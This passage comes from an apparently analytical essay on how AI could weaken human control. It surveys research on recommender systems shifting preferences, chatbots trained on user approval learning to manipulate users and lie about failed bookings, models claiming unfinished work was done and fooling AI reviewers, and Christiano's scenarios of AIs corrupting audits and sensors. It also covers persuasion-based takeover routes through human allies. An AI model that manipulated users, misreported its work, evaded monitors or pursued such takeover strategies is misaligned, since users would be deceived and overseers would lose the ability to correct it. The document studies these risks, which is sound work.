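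Kokotajlo suspected that companies would not have to prompt their chatbots to talk this way. In a comment on the essay, he described asking GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, for its opinion of an imaginary bill to stop chatbots persuading people. In five trials, its answers supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and were confused once. He expected chatbots to pick up both positions from public debate, and thought that the position they expressed would then depend on which replies were rewarded. If users preferred chatbots that pleaded for moral status, developers could unintentionally produce chatbots that opposed restrictions.

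His main criticism was that Barnes concentrated on extreme cases. He did not expect even her moderate standards to be met within five years. He argued that AI could do serious damage without companions if, by 2026, it had made censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective.

### How the forecasts have fared

The forecasts about technology have been more accurate than those about its effects. Chatbots became good conversationalists well before AGI, as Kokotajlo thought they might. Barnes expected realistic conversation and video within about five years, and both now exist. AI systems can also out-persuade human experts in written conversation, a result Clark (2026) calls definitive in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research.

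The results that Clark describes fall short of highly competent persuasion as Barnes defined it. The experiments looked at people's views on policy and their donations to charity. Barnes's test is whether people who know that an AI may be lying still prefer it to other sources several days later, and nobody appears to have run that test.

Assistants probably come closest to meeting Barnes's standard, since many people already ask them for advice they cannot check. But nobody has established that half of users trust an assistant above their friends and let it choose most of what they read. Some people have formed strong bonds with AI companions, but half would have to do so, and the companions would need as much influence as a partner. We also don't know yet whether the year's gap she requires will occur, because AI systems cannot yet plan reliably over months across many kinds of work.

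The clearest failed prediction is about propaganda. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. Collier's interview with him, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), called the forecast's predictions "frighteningly accurate". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also praised the forecast, but noted that the expected rise in AI-generated propaganda had not happened. Potential propagandists may have lacked the interest rather than the means. Either way, the absence of this rise counts against the view that people will use persuasive AI on a large scale as soon as they can.

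We can't easily check his figures for censorship and propaganda in 2026. He said at the time that he would love researchers to track the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda. Without such records, it is hard to know how much either has changed.

### Whether a small advantage would be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI might not have to be much more persuasive than the best human politicians to gain power, because it could choose human allies and help them take over a country. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each gained that much power, so an AI with at least their political skill should be able to help someone else do it. The allied ruler could then order people to build the infrastructure the AI needed to do without them, as twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever their armies needed. The essay presents this as the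 least that a superhuman persuader could achieve, and says such an AI would probably have faster routes to power.

One objection is that successful dictators were lucky. The essay answers that an AI could wait for a crisis, perhaps mass unemployment caused by AI, and could support many allies at once. If each of a hundred allies had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But the chances would not be independent, because people who discovered one alliance would be on their guard against the others.

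The essay was a reply to someone who thought that power works like an efficient market, in which traders quickly use up any easy profit. Rivals for power should likewise leave few easy ways of gaining it. Societies also adapt. A computer can be working normally one minute and hacked the next, but people notice strange events, change their behaviour and push back. A commenter suggested that AI might spread power more evenly by letting more people compete in persuasion. Another possibility raised in the discussion was that a small group would use its expensive machines to dominate everyone else.

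The essay's examples partly support the view that societies push back. Coalitions of other states defeated Napoleon, who died in exile, and destroyed Hitler's government after twelve years in power. But the resistance took years and millions of people died in the process, and Lenin and Stalin held power until they died. An AI that needed only a few years in control could succeed even if its human ally later lost power.

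It is also unclear whether AI could recruit the right allies. The essay cites people who have ruined their own lives under a chatbot's influence as evidence that some people are already easy to manipulate, though it accepts that they are probably more mentally ill than average. One commenter noted that winning a structured argument takes very different skills from building a cult. Another imagined talented people growing attached to a likeable AI and seeking power for it. But this commenter's own impression was that young technical professionals, who would be the most useful, are unusually resistant to such attachments.

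Even if the argument is right, most people's values could stay the same. Dictators rely on force as well as persuasion, and many of their subjects would resist if they could. An AI that ruled through a dictator would be overpowering people with human help, without removing their will to resist.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes a scenario closer to the repeal of the shutdown law, in which an AI that cannot safely seize power builds public support and gradually changes what society considers acceptable. The limits on an AI depend partly on people's values, so if those values change, the AI may be able to do what it wants without breaking any rules. The paper presents this scenario as very uncertain. It requires AI to remain moderately capable for a long time and one system to stay ahead of its rivals, which might otherwise expose it. It also relies on a claim, based on a loose reading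 of history rather than a study, that perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the public readily take up fanatical new beliefs. Commenters added that the AI need not be misaligned, because a company could tell its own system to win public support in the same way.

A misaligned system might have good reason to prefer persuasion to a violent takeover. *partial value takeover without world takeover* points out that a small share of influence over the future may be worth more to an AI than a tiny chance of controlling all of it. For example, an AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of total takeover would do better on average by securing 1 per cent of the future through persuasion. The essay leaves open whether the result would be bad, since people might also benefit from a gradual change.

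Societies may find it harder to push back against this than against an attempted coup, because opinion could shift as gradually as it did before the repeal, with no particular day on which to raise the alarm. Still, people sometimes react strongly to slow influence that is hard to see. Barnes observed that many people were outraged about social media's influence on elections, even though the effect was probably small, and she expected at least as much outrage if evidence of AI-powered political persuasion emerged. She was less confident that outrage would help, because it was not obvious to her that Facebook's fact-checking had improved public debate.

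## The view that optimizing for what people want changes what they want

Preference shift could also change people's values without anyone trying to persuade them. A company that rewards a system for clicks or approving ratings rewards it both for serving people better and for making them easier to satisfy, even if the company intends only the first.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed, are typically designed to maximise the chance that a user clicks. Russell argued that changing people so that their clicks become more predictable achieves this better than showing them things they already like to click on. He thought that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so a system that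 learns from its results would push users towards the extremes. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

### A worked example

Suppose a news app's monthly score is the share of recommended articles that a reader opens. She has broad interests and opens half of what the app recommends, so the app scores 0.5 a month if it serves her current tastes. It could instead fill her feed with stories about one long political feud. She opens few of these in the first month, and the app scores 0.2, but she develops a taste for them, and the app scores 0.9 every month after that.

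| Months counted | Serving her present taste | Shifting her taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Shifting her taste loses the app 0.3 at the start and gains it 0.4 in each later month, so there is a net gain as soon as the app counts two months. A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and repeats those that bring more reward, so it could arrive at this strategy by trying it on enough readers, even if nobody at the company wants readers who are obsessed with a feud.

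The figures in the table apply only if the shift works on every reader. If it worked on only some, and the rest went back to opening half of their old mix of articles, it would have to work on more than 75 per cent of readers to be worth attempting over two months, but only about 19 per cent over five months. Planning further ahead therefore makes even unreliable influence worthwhile.

Russell claimed that this was already happening, which is harder to support than the claim that it could happen. Tastes may be so hard to change that a recommender gains far more from getting better at predicting the ones people already have. It is also weak evidence of a change in taste when someone becomes more predictable. A person who discovers a new video channel and then watches everything on it has become more predictable, but she may have had a taste for such videos all along.

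### Whose preferences should judge the result

By the fifth month the reader is opening nearly every story and would probably say that she likes the app. Whether it served her well depends on which of her tastes we use to score it. Suppose she would rate the feud stories at 0.2 every month by her original taste, and at 0.9 by her new taste, including those she ignored at first. Shifting her taste then scores 3.8 if we rate each month by the taste she had at the time, 4.5 by her final taste, and 1.0 by her original taste. Leaving her taste alone scores 2.5 by all three measures, because her taste never changes.

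Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI system that makes a series of decisions. The model consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes, so using this standard model means assuming that the person's preferences don't either.

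Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states, θ, that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same step can get a high reward under one θ and a low one under another. The rule for what happens next becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The AI system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world.

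Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have. In their example, an AI system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. The first showing scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later showing scores +100 by his new ones. The total is back to zero after two steps, and from the third step onwards the system scores higher by converting him than by doing nothing. The situation is normatively ambiguous because Bob would originally want the system never to show him this material, but once he believed it, he would want the system always to show it.

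They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the change from one to the other is irreversible. Suppose a system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it could without the change. A system that maximises the person's reward as she experiences it at the time will then cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. For the news app, two months is far enough.

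A short horizon can also encourage bad influence, so keeping systems short-sighted may not solve the problem. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but erodes readers' trust over time, so only a short-sighted system has an incentive to use it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. They found a case where each answer either rewards influence that seems wrong or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

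| Objective | What the system maximises | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person's preferences at that step | It pays to create preferences that are easy to satisfy. |
| Final reward | The score of every step by her preferences at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even in a single step. |
| Initial reward | The score of every step by her preferences at the start | It can lock in views she would have outgrown, or make her miserable in pursuit of an old goal. |
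| Natural shifts reward | The score by the preferences she would have had at each step without the AI | It gives up on helping her to improve on those preferences, and can still reward influence. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her preferences to develop as they would have without the AI | Often the only such policy is to do nothing. |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable. |
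| Privileged reward | The score by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still push her away from it. |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible set of her preferences rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that no other such policy improves on for one set without doing worse by another | Where the sets disagree sharply, only doing nothing may qualify. |

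The failure of initial reward is the least obvious, because a system that ignores future preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapted a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences motivates him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him writing poetry he has come to loathe.

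Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to optimizing real-time reward, because they count each click when the user makes it. Developers usually train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers they have already read, which is closer to final reward. This training rewards whatever wins over the person comparing the answers, including flattery and leaving out awkward information. Dai's plan to rely on idealised humans is a form of privileged reward.

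We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. If Bob were avoiding piano lessons that he would later love, the model could be identical, but most people would approve of the influence. Under the definition of value corruption, the difference between these cases would depend on whether Bob endorses the process that changed him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent this directly, because its reward functions score steps and not the move from one set of preferences to another. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences count.

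### What happens with simulated users

A system will exploit changeable tastes only if its training allows it to learn that doing so increases its reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied which training methods allow this. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives, as when a feed changes its readers. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the algorithm does not act on it.

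One of their tests was a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The researchers set the learners to count only the current round, so they should have refused to cooperate, and ordinary learners almost always refused. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often ended up cooperating, because learners that happened to cooperate tended to score higher and be copied. Q-learning, another common method, involved no such population, but it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Engineers can therefore create a far-sighted system while believing that it considers only the present.

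Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service over 20 trials. Showing readers a topic made them more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top story became less likely to return. A recommender trained with population-based training became accurate sooner than an ordinary one and caused bigger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. When the two were equally accurate, it caused more change only if accuracy was above 60 per cent, so the problem may grow as systems improve.

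The researchers designed their simulated readers to be changeable, so the experiment is evidence about training methods but not about people. Part of the recommender's gain also came from driving away readers whose clicks were hard to predict, which makes an audience more uniform without changing anyone's values. Someone looking at the app's data could easily think that moderates had changed their views when they had left.

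In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how recommenders change the preferences of simulated users. These users gradually adopted whatever preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, a pattern taken from an economic model. Users with certain preferences also made more predictable choices, which created an incentive for a recommender to move everyone towards those preferences. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with a far-sighted one that maximised engagement over the whole interaction. They then added a penalised version of the far-sighted recommender, which also earned reward for content that users would have liked if their preferences had stayed the same or had developed under a random feed.

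| Preferences used to score the content | Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Far-sighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, with content that users would have rated as worthless under their original preferences. The short-sighted one shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept users much closer to their original preferences but reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that a company competing for attention might be unwilling to accept.

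The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which a recommender would benefit from manipulating preferences, and did not claim that real users would respond in the same way. They proposed that, before releasing a new recommender, companies use records of past interactions to predict how it would change people. In the simulation, a model trained on such records estimated users' preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true model of how those preferences changed.

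### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free and have a commercial reason to train on them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training might do. The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and other language models played the users. Some of these users wanted support for a harmful habit, some were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, some asked about politics, and some asked the chatbot to book a ticket with a tool that didn't work.

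Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political opinions and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, changed in similar ways.

The researchers then made the simulated therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training, so a company relying on those tests would have missed this behaviour. Attempts to correct the training had mixed results. When another model filtered out harmful examples, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began to talk users out of travelling.

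Most of this exploits preferences that the users already had. Someone who wants to hear that drinking is fine, and hears it, has not changed her values. The closest thing to a preference shift came from users who were undecided about a harmful act. The chatbot learned to make them more likely to go ahead, for instance by not mentioning the drawbacks. Their later ratings rose because the researchers had specified that users who went ahead would enjoy it, an assumption the researchers described as unrealistic.

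The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimise over as many as ten exchanges, training became unstable and the chatbot did not behave noticeably worse. The incentive in the news app example depends on rewards that arrive much later, and the researchers found no sign that current training methods could exploit such delayed rewards in conversation. They expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

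They did not use real users, partly because of the cost and partly because exposing people to such a chatbot would be hard to justify. There is some evidence that real users' ratings could favor the same behavior. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of how people use language models in practice, found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained a model on those ratings without correcting for this would reward the distortion.

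### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments on social media users have found smaller effects than Russell's argument would suggest. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers alter the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave randomly selected Facebook and Instagram users three months of a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the usual algorithm, but their political polarisation and knowledge did not measurably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), an experiment with more than 23,000 participants, Nyhan and colleagues showed users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect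 on any of eight political attitudes.

These null results make it unlikely that the algorithms were strongly polarising people from month to month. They are weaker evidence against slow change, because participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years, and a taste acquired over that time might survive three months without them. The comparison would also miss any effect on society as a whole, because people with chronological feeds still hear from friends, journalists and politicians who respond to what the algorithm promotes.

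A later experiment did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension showed people more or fewer of them. This changed people's warmth towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to about three years of change across the country.

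The reranking experiment may have found an effect because it targeted the kind of post most likely to affect how people feel about opponents, whereas the earlier experiments changed the feed more broadly. But the researchers chose which way to shift people's feelings. Their result therefore makes it more plausible that a recommender could change people's attitudes, but not that one would learn to do so to get more clicks. Warmth towards a party is also an attitude rather than a value, and someone can come to dislike her opponents a little more and still care just as much about democracy.

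### A culture that no longer depends on people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus on slow changes that are too diffuse for an experiment to detect. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. Voting and consumer choice also help, but may matter less than this dependence. If AI systems could replace people in most roles, the dependence would end, and people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

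Their account of culture borrows from evolution. Ideas, habits and values compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed human hosts. Helping their hosts often helped them spread. Harmful ones spread too, sometimes by exploiting human weaknesses, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage.

This limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture. Ideas could then spread because AI systems reproduce them easily or benefit from them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People shared their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text that developers used to train later models. Although nobody set out to preserve the character, even models from other companies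 now readily imitate it when given a few lines of prompting. The harm from this was small.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry, like Dai, that AI could invent things people find hard to resist faster than people learn to handle them. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and would have less time to become wary of charming digital partners and clever propaganda.

In the milder outcome, people might enjoy more art, advice and affection than ever but have little say in how their culture develops. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are flourishing artistically but remain marginal in the countries around them. In the extreme outcome, people barely understand the cultural battles between AI systems and become a resource in them. Kulveit and colleagues explain how cultural evolution could stop favouring people,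 but do not measure whether it has started to.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat people as onlookers. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes many feedback loops that worsen the problem but, on his reading, none in which people notice and push back. Past technological upheavals repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. AI also threatens skilled professionals, so its opponents may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

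Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, which makes the history less reassuring. *Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people would fail to coordinate to stop the process because companies with a financial interest in replacing people would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. Jedlička similarly imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry and who defend it against those it has harmed. But their support would come from self-interest, so it could end when their jobs did.

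The disagreement is partly about whether AI would change people's values before or after it did them obvious harm. The Luddites resisted because they still valued their trade and their independence. If AI changed people's values first, they might not feel a comparable loss to organise around. The serious conflict Jedlička predicts seems more likely if the harm came first, as it did for the Luddites.

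### From changed tastes to acceptance of AI control

Even a large change in tastes need not make people more willing to accept AI control. The reader absorbed in a political feud could hold any view about AI. Russell expected recommenders to produce extremists, who do not usually accept control easily. If angry stories about AI attracted the most clicks, a recommender would spread anger about AI. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to agree with users' political opinions would presumably have agreed with a user who wanted to ban chatbots.

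The most direct link is that a system gets nothing from someone who has stopped using it. Suppose the news app gets 0.5 a month by serving the reader's original taste, but each month there is a 20 per cent chance that she leaves for good. Over five months, its expected total is about 1.7 instead of 2.5. Making her unwilling to leave would therefore add about 0.8, and a system trained for long-term use could learn to do this by encouraging attachment or easing her doubts about the app. If many products did this, they would push people towards trusting the AI systems they use.

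For the shutdown law to be repealed, the voters would still have to extend their attachment from one product to AI systems in general, and then go from wanting to keep those systems to thinking it wrong to restrict them. Companies could encourage both steps by campaigning against regulation, as *Gradual Disempowerment* expects, but that would be deliberate persuasion, not a side effect of giving people what they want. Without such a campaign, growing dependence on AI might even increase support for controls. People depend on banks and electricity companies and still vote for governments that regulate them.

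## The view that people would be falsely reassured, not changed

Some writers expect people to lose control of AI because they are falsely reassured. In this view, people keep their values but stop objecting because the reports and measurements they rely on look good and the advisers they trust see no problem. They may then leave controls on AI unused even though they want them. Christiano has described versions of this since 2019.

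### Getting what can be measured

In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good.

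Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. Suppose a city judges its police by the number of reported crimes and by how safe residents say they feel. At first, preventing crime may be the best way to improve both figures. But once enough strategies have been tried, hiding failures and suppressing complaints may work better. Similarly, investors might own more and more on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has had an effect on the world.

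People would notice some of these failures and improve the measures. But as the system grew more complicated, they would find this work too hard and hand it to AI systems that were themselves pursuing something measurable. Christiano thought most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, though many would vaguely sense it. Well-informed people would have legitimate reasons to disagree, since people really would be getting richer, and AI systems that served the wrong goals might look no worse than corrupt officials or corporate lobbyists.

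Christiano also imagined laws that seem to succeed because someone has constructed convincing narratives about "where the world is going and what's important". This goes beyond false reassurance, because a person who accepts a new account of what is important may have changed her values as well as her beliefs.

### A world built to report no trouble

His 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, follows the process to its end. AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons in ways people can no longer understand, so people judge them by results. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

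Developers can respond sensibly to each failure by penalising systems for frauds discovered later, adding more cameras and auditing the auditors. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano compared such a system to an employee who cares only about a good performance review. A manager who discovers that last week's report was false can base the next review on a whole month, and later on several years. Each extension fixes the problems seen so far, and the employee does a lot of useful work in the meantime, so carrying on isn't obviously foolish.

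Suppose a company has 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which conceal serious faults, and its audits find 95 of those. Withdrawing the 95 reduces the share with concealed faults from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But another audit of the same kind will find nothing, and it would also find nothing if 50 faulty systems were left instead of five, so the clean result is very little evidence of how many faults remain.

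If the company retrains the faulty systems instead of withdrawing them, the retraining might not fix them. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, said that a system penalised for bad behaviour might learn to behave well, or might learn to avoid only the bad behaviour that people are likely to detect. Both lessons fit the training equally well, and he did not know which one a system would learn.

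Late in the 2021 story, people can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Some AI auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people would understand. People grow numb to warnings. Eventually machines corrupt the sensors, replace the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

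The people in the story are only partly reassured. Many are frightened, and for some time they could still shut the whole system down. They hold back because a country that stopped alone would fall behind its military rivals, and because life is improving in every way they can measure. Competition therefore helps prevent resistance, as false reassurance is meant to. It also makes people less able to act on a warning, even one they believe.

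Christiano did not present the story as his main forecast. He assumed that alignment was harder, and that society handled AI more competently, than he expected. He thought slower progress would make the story much less frightening, since people would have time to solve the problems. He also thought things would probably go wrong earlier and more messily, with AI systems openly committing fraud and people yelling at each other, which would be much harder to overlook. In his 2023 talk he put the probability of the kind of failures he was describing in the "tens of percent" and said that, if the problem was real, researchers would probably see clear experimental evidence of it beforehand. He also explained that many AI systems would have to fail together, because other systems could expose a single dishonest one.

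### Relying on an adviser that is usually right

False reassurance could also work on one person at a time. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that the main problem will be ordinary reliance on a system that is nearly always right, rather than the salesman's pitch people imagine. Users benefit from trusting such a system, and its false claims look exactly like its true ones.

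If an AI adviser is right 99 times in 100, someone who checks every claim makes 99 unnecessary checks for each error she finds. She will probably stop checking, and a rival who never checked will have worked faster. Even if a correction gets past the AI's filtering of what she reads, it has to compete with several sources that seem independent but all got their information from the AI.

A commenter replied that the essay was about the "temptation to defer" to a competent system, which requires little skill at persuasion. The commenter added that human experts also give politicians slanted advice, often by exaggerating the threats in their own field, and that this has not destroyed democracies. The essay's author answered that a human adviser can influence only a few decision-makers, who do most of the important thinking themselves. The commenter accepted that the temptation to defer would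 be strong with much more capable AI. They disagreed largely about which systems they had in mind and whether "persuasion" was the right word for the danger.

People already defer to AI in ways that fit this account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent style or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could also overwhelm human oversight, long before the output is too difficult for experts to understand. It quotes the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who said there was no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had written.

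*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes AI systems that misrepresented their work, which none of the earlier studies required. It draws mostly on one researcher's experience of giving long, difficult tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often claimed to have finished when they had skipped the harder parts. Their write-ups sometimes convinced other AI systems that were reviewing the work, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better.

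The essay connects this behaviour to Christiano's 2021 story, but today's models differ greatly from the auditors in it. The researcher saw no sign of intentional sabotage, and a model that had skipped part of a task usually said so when asked directly. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced on tasks like these within a year. The essay predicts that something similar will persist on work that is very hard to check, which is the kind of work Christiano's argument applies to.

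### One regulator and four tests

Suppose a regulator has the power to suspend an AI system that manages medicines for a country's hospitals. She used the power twice in the system's early years but has not used it in the past five years. The system's errors now seriously injure 40 patients a year, and she has always said she would suspend it if the number passed ten.

In one version of the case, the system's reports falsely show three injuries a year, and she believes them. In the other, the reports correctly show 40, but after years of small nudges from her AI assistant, she no longer thinks people should overrule such systems. Her new view would once have appalled her, and she would object to the nudging if she understood it. Four tests help distinguish the two versions.

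| Test | False data | Changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Would she object if shown the truth? | Yes. She would suspend the system. | No. She already knows about the injuries. |
| Would an independent audit restore her opposition? | Yes, if she trusts the auditors more than the reports. | Not by counting injuries. Evidence of the nudging might do it. |
| Does the change outlast the AI's influence? | Probably not for long, once accurate figures reach her. | Probably, though nobody knows for how long. |
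| Can surveys detect it? | Only by comparing her beliefs with the facts, since her principles are the same. | Yes, if someone asked about her principles before and after. |

The first two tests can give different results. A falsely reassured regulator would object to what was happening if she accepted the truth about it, but she may never accept it. Suppose the auditors report 40 injuries, and her assistant, which has been right about everything she could check, says they counted ordinary side effects as injuries. She might reasonably believe the assistant. An audit also needs a source of information that the AI system does not control, such as the patients. By the end of Christiano's story, no such source is left.

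The result of the third test depends on what replaces the AI's influence. If the hospitals closed their own reporting offices years ago, turning off the system's reports would leave the regulator with no new figures, and she might keep believing the old ones. Changed values could also fade if they needed daily reinforcement from the assistant.

For the survey test, pollsters would have to ask separately whether people think today's AI systems are safe and whether they think people should be able to shut down a harmful one. If confidence in safety rises while support for the power to shut down harmful systems holds steady, people may have been reassured, rightly or wrongly. Falling support for that power would suggest a change in values, although some people might just think it was no longer needed. Asking about a system known to be causing serious harm would help to separate those two groups.

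An opinion poll would not pick up a single regulator, but her decisions leave a record. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in government, proposes monitoring how often officials reject an AI system's recommendations. If an official never does, or seems to do so at random, that would be evidence that nobody is meaningfully overseeing the system. In both versions of our case, the regulator goes five years without a suspension, so monitoring would flag her record but not identify the cause. A regulator whose system really was safe would have the same record.

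She might also know about the 40 injuries and wish she could suspend the system, but leave it running because the hospitals have no other way to manage their medicines. Someone using only the first two tests would wrongly conclude that her values had changed, because neither the truth nor an audit would alter what she does. Asking what she would do if a replacement were available would distinguish her case from a real change in values. The frightened people in Christiano's story are in her position, since they would gladly slow down if their rivals did too.

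### How the two routes combine

Trust can sustain a false belief even after someone starts to check it. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts, many of them attempts to check the model's advice. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to respond with more statistics in its favour. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept to its original conclusion. If they continued, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

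The consultants were trying to correct a possible false belief, and their questions prompted the model to try to persuade them. The same could happen to a regulator who asked her AI assistant about a suspicious figure. But the study used an old model and a business exercise, and it didn't examine whether anyone's values changed. The researchers recommended checking facts outside the chat, which would protect someone only if she still wanted to check.

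A person may gradually stop wanting to check an AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that interactions people find helpful or satisfying can still weaken the independence and scepticism that oversight requires. If she comes to see checking as rude or slightly paranoid, rather than just being too busy to do it, one of her standards has changed and not only a habit. That standard would have helped her discover the false belief.

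Habits built on false beliefs could become values in a similar way. During five years of reassuring reports, the regulator might cut the number of inspectors and recruit staff who regard suspension as a crude measure from a time when people were more nervous. When the true figures come out, she is horrified, because she remembers why she wanted the power. Her younger colleagues have never seen anyone use it and think 40 injuries are acceptable in return for a good system. Nobody set out to change their values, but this could still be value corruption, because their values grew out of false beliefs.

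That outcome is a conjecture, and exposing the deception could have the opposite effect. People who learn that an institution has deceived them for years often turn against it more strongly than if it had been honest about its failures. Their reaction may depend on how long the deception lasted and how many people remember what came before it.

Dai worries about moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. This case is hard to classify as either false belief or changed values, because someone who accepts such an argument acquires a false belief, if moral claims can be false, and may change her values in doing so.

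### Which is likelier, and which would last

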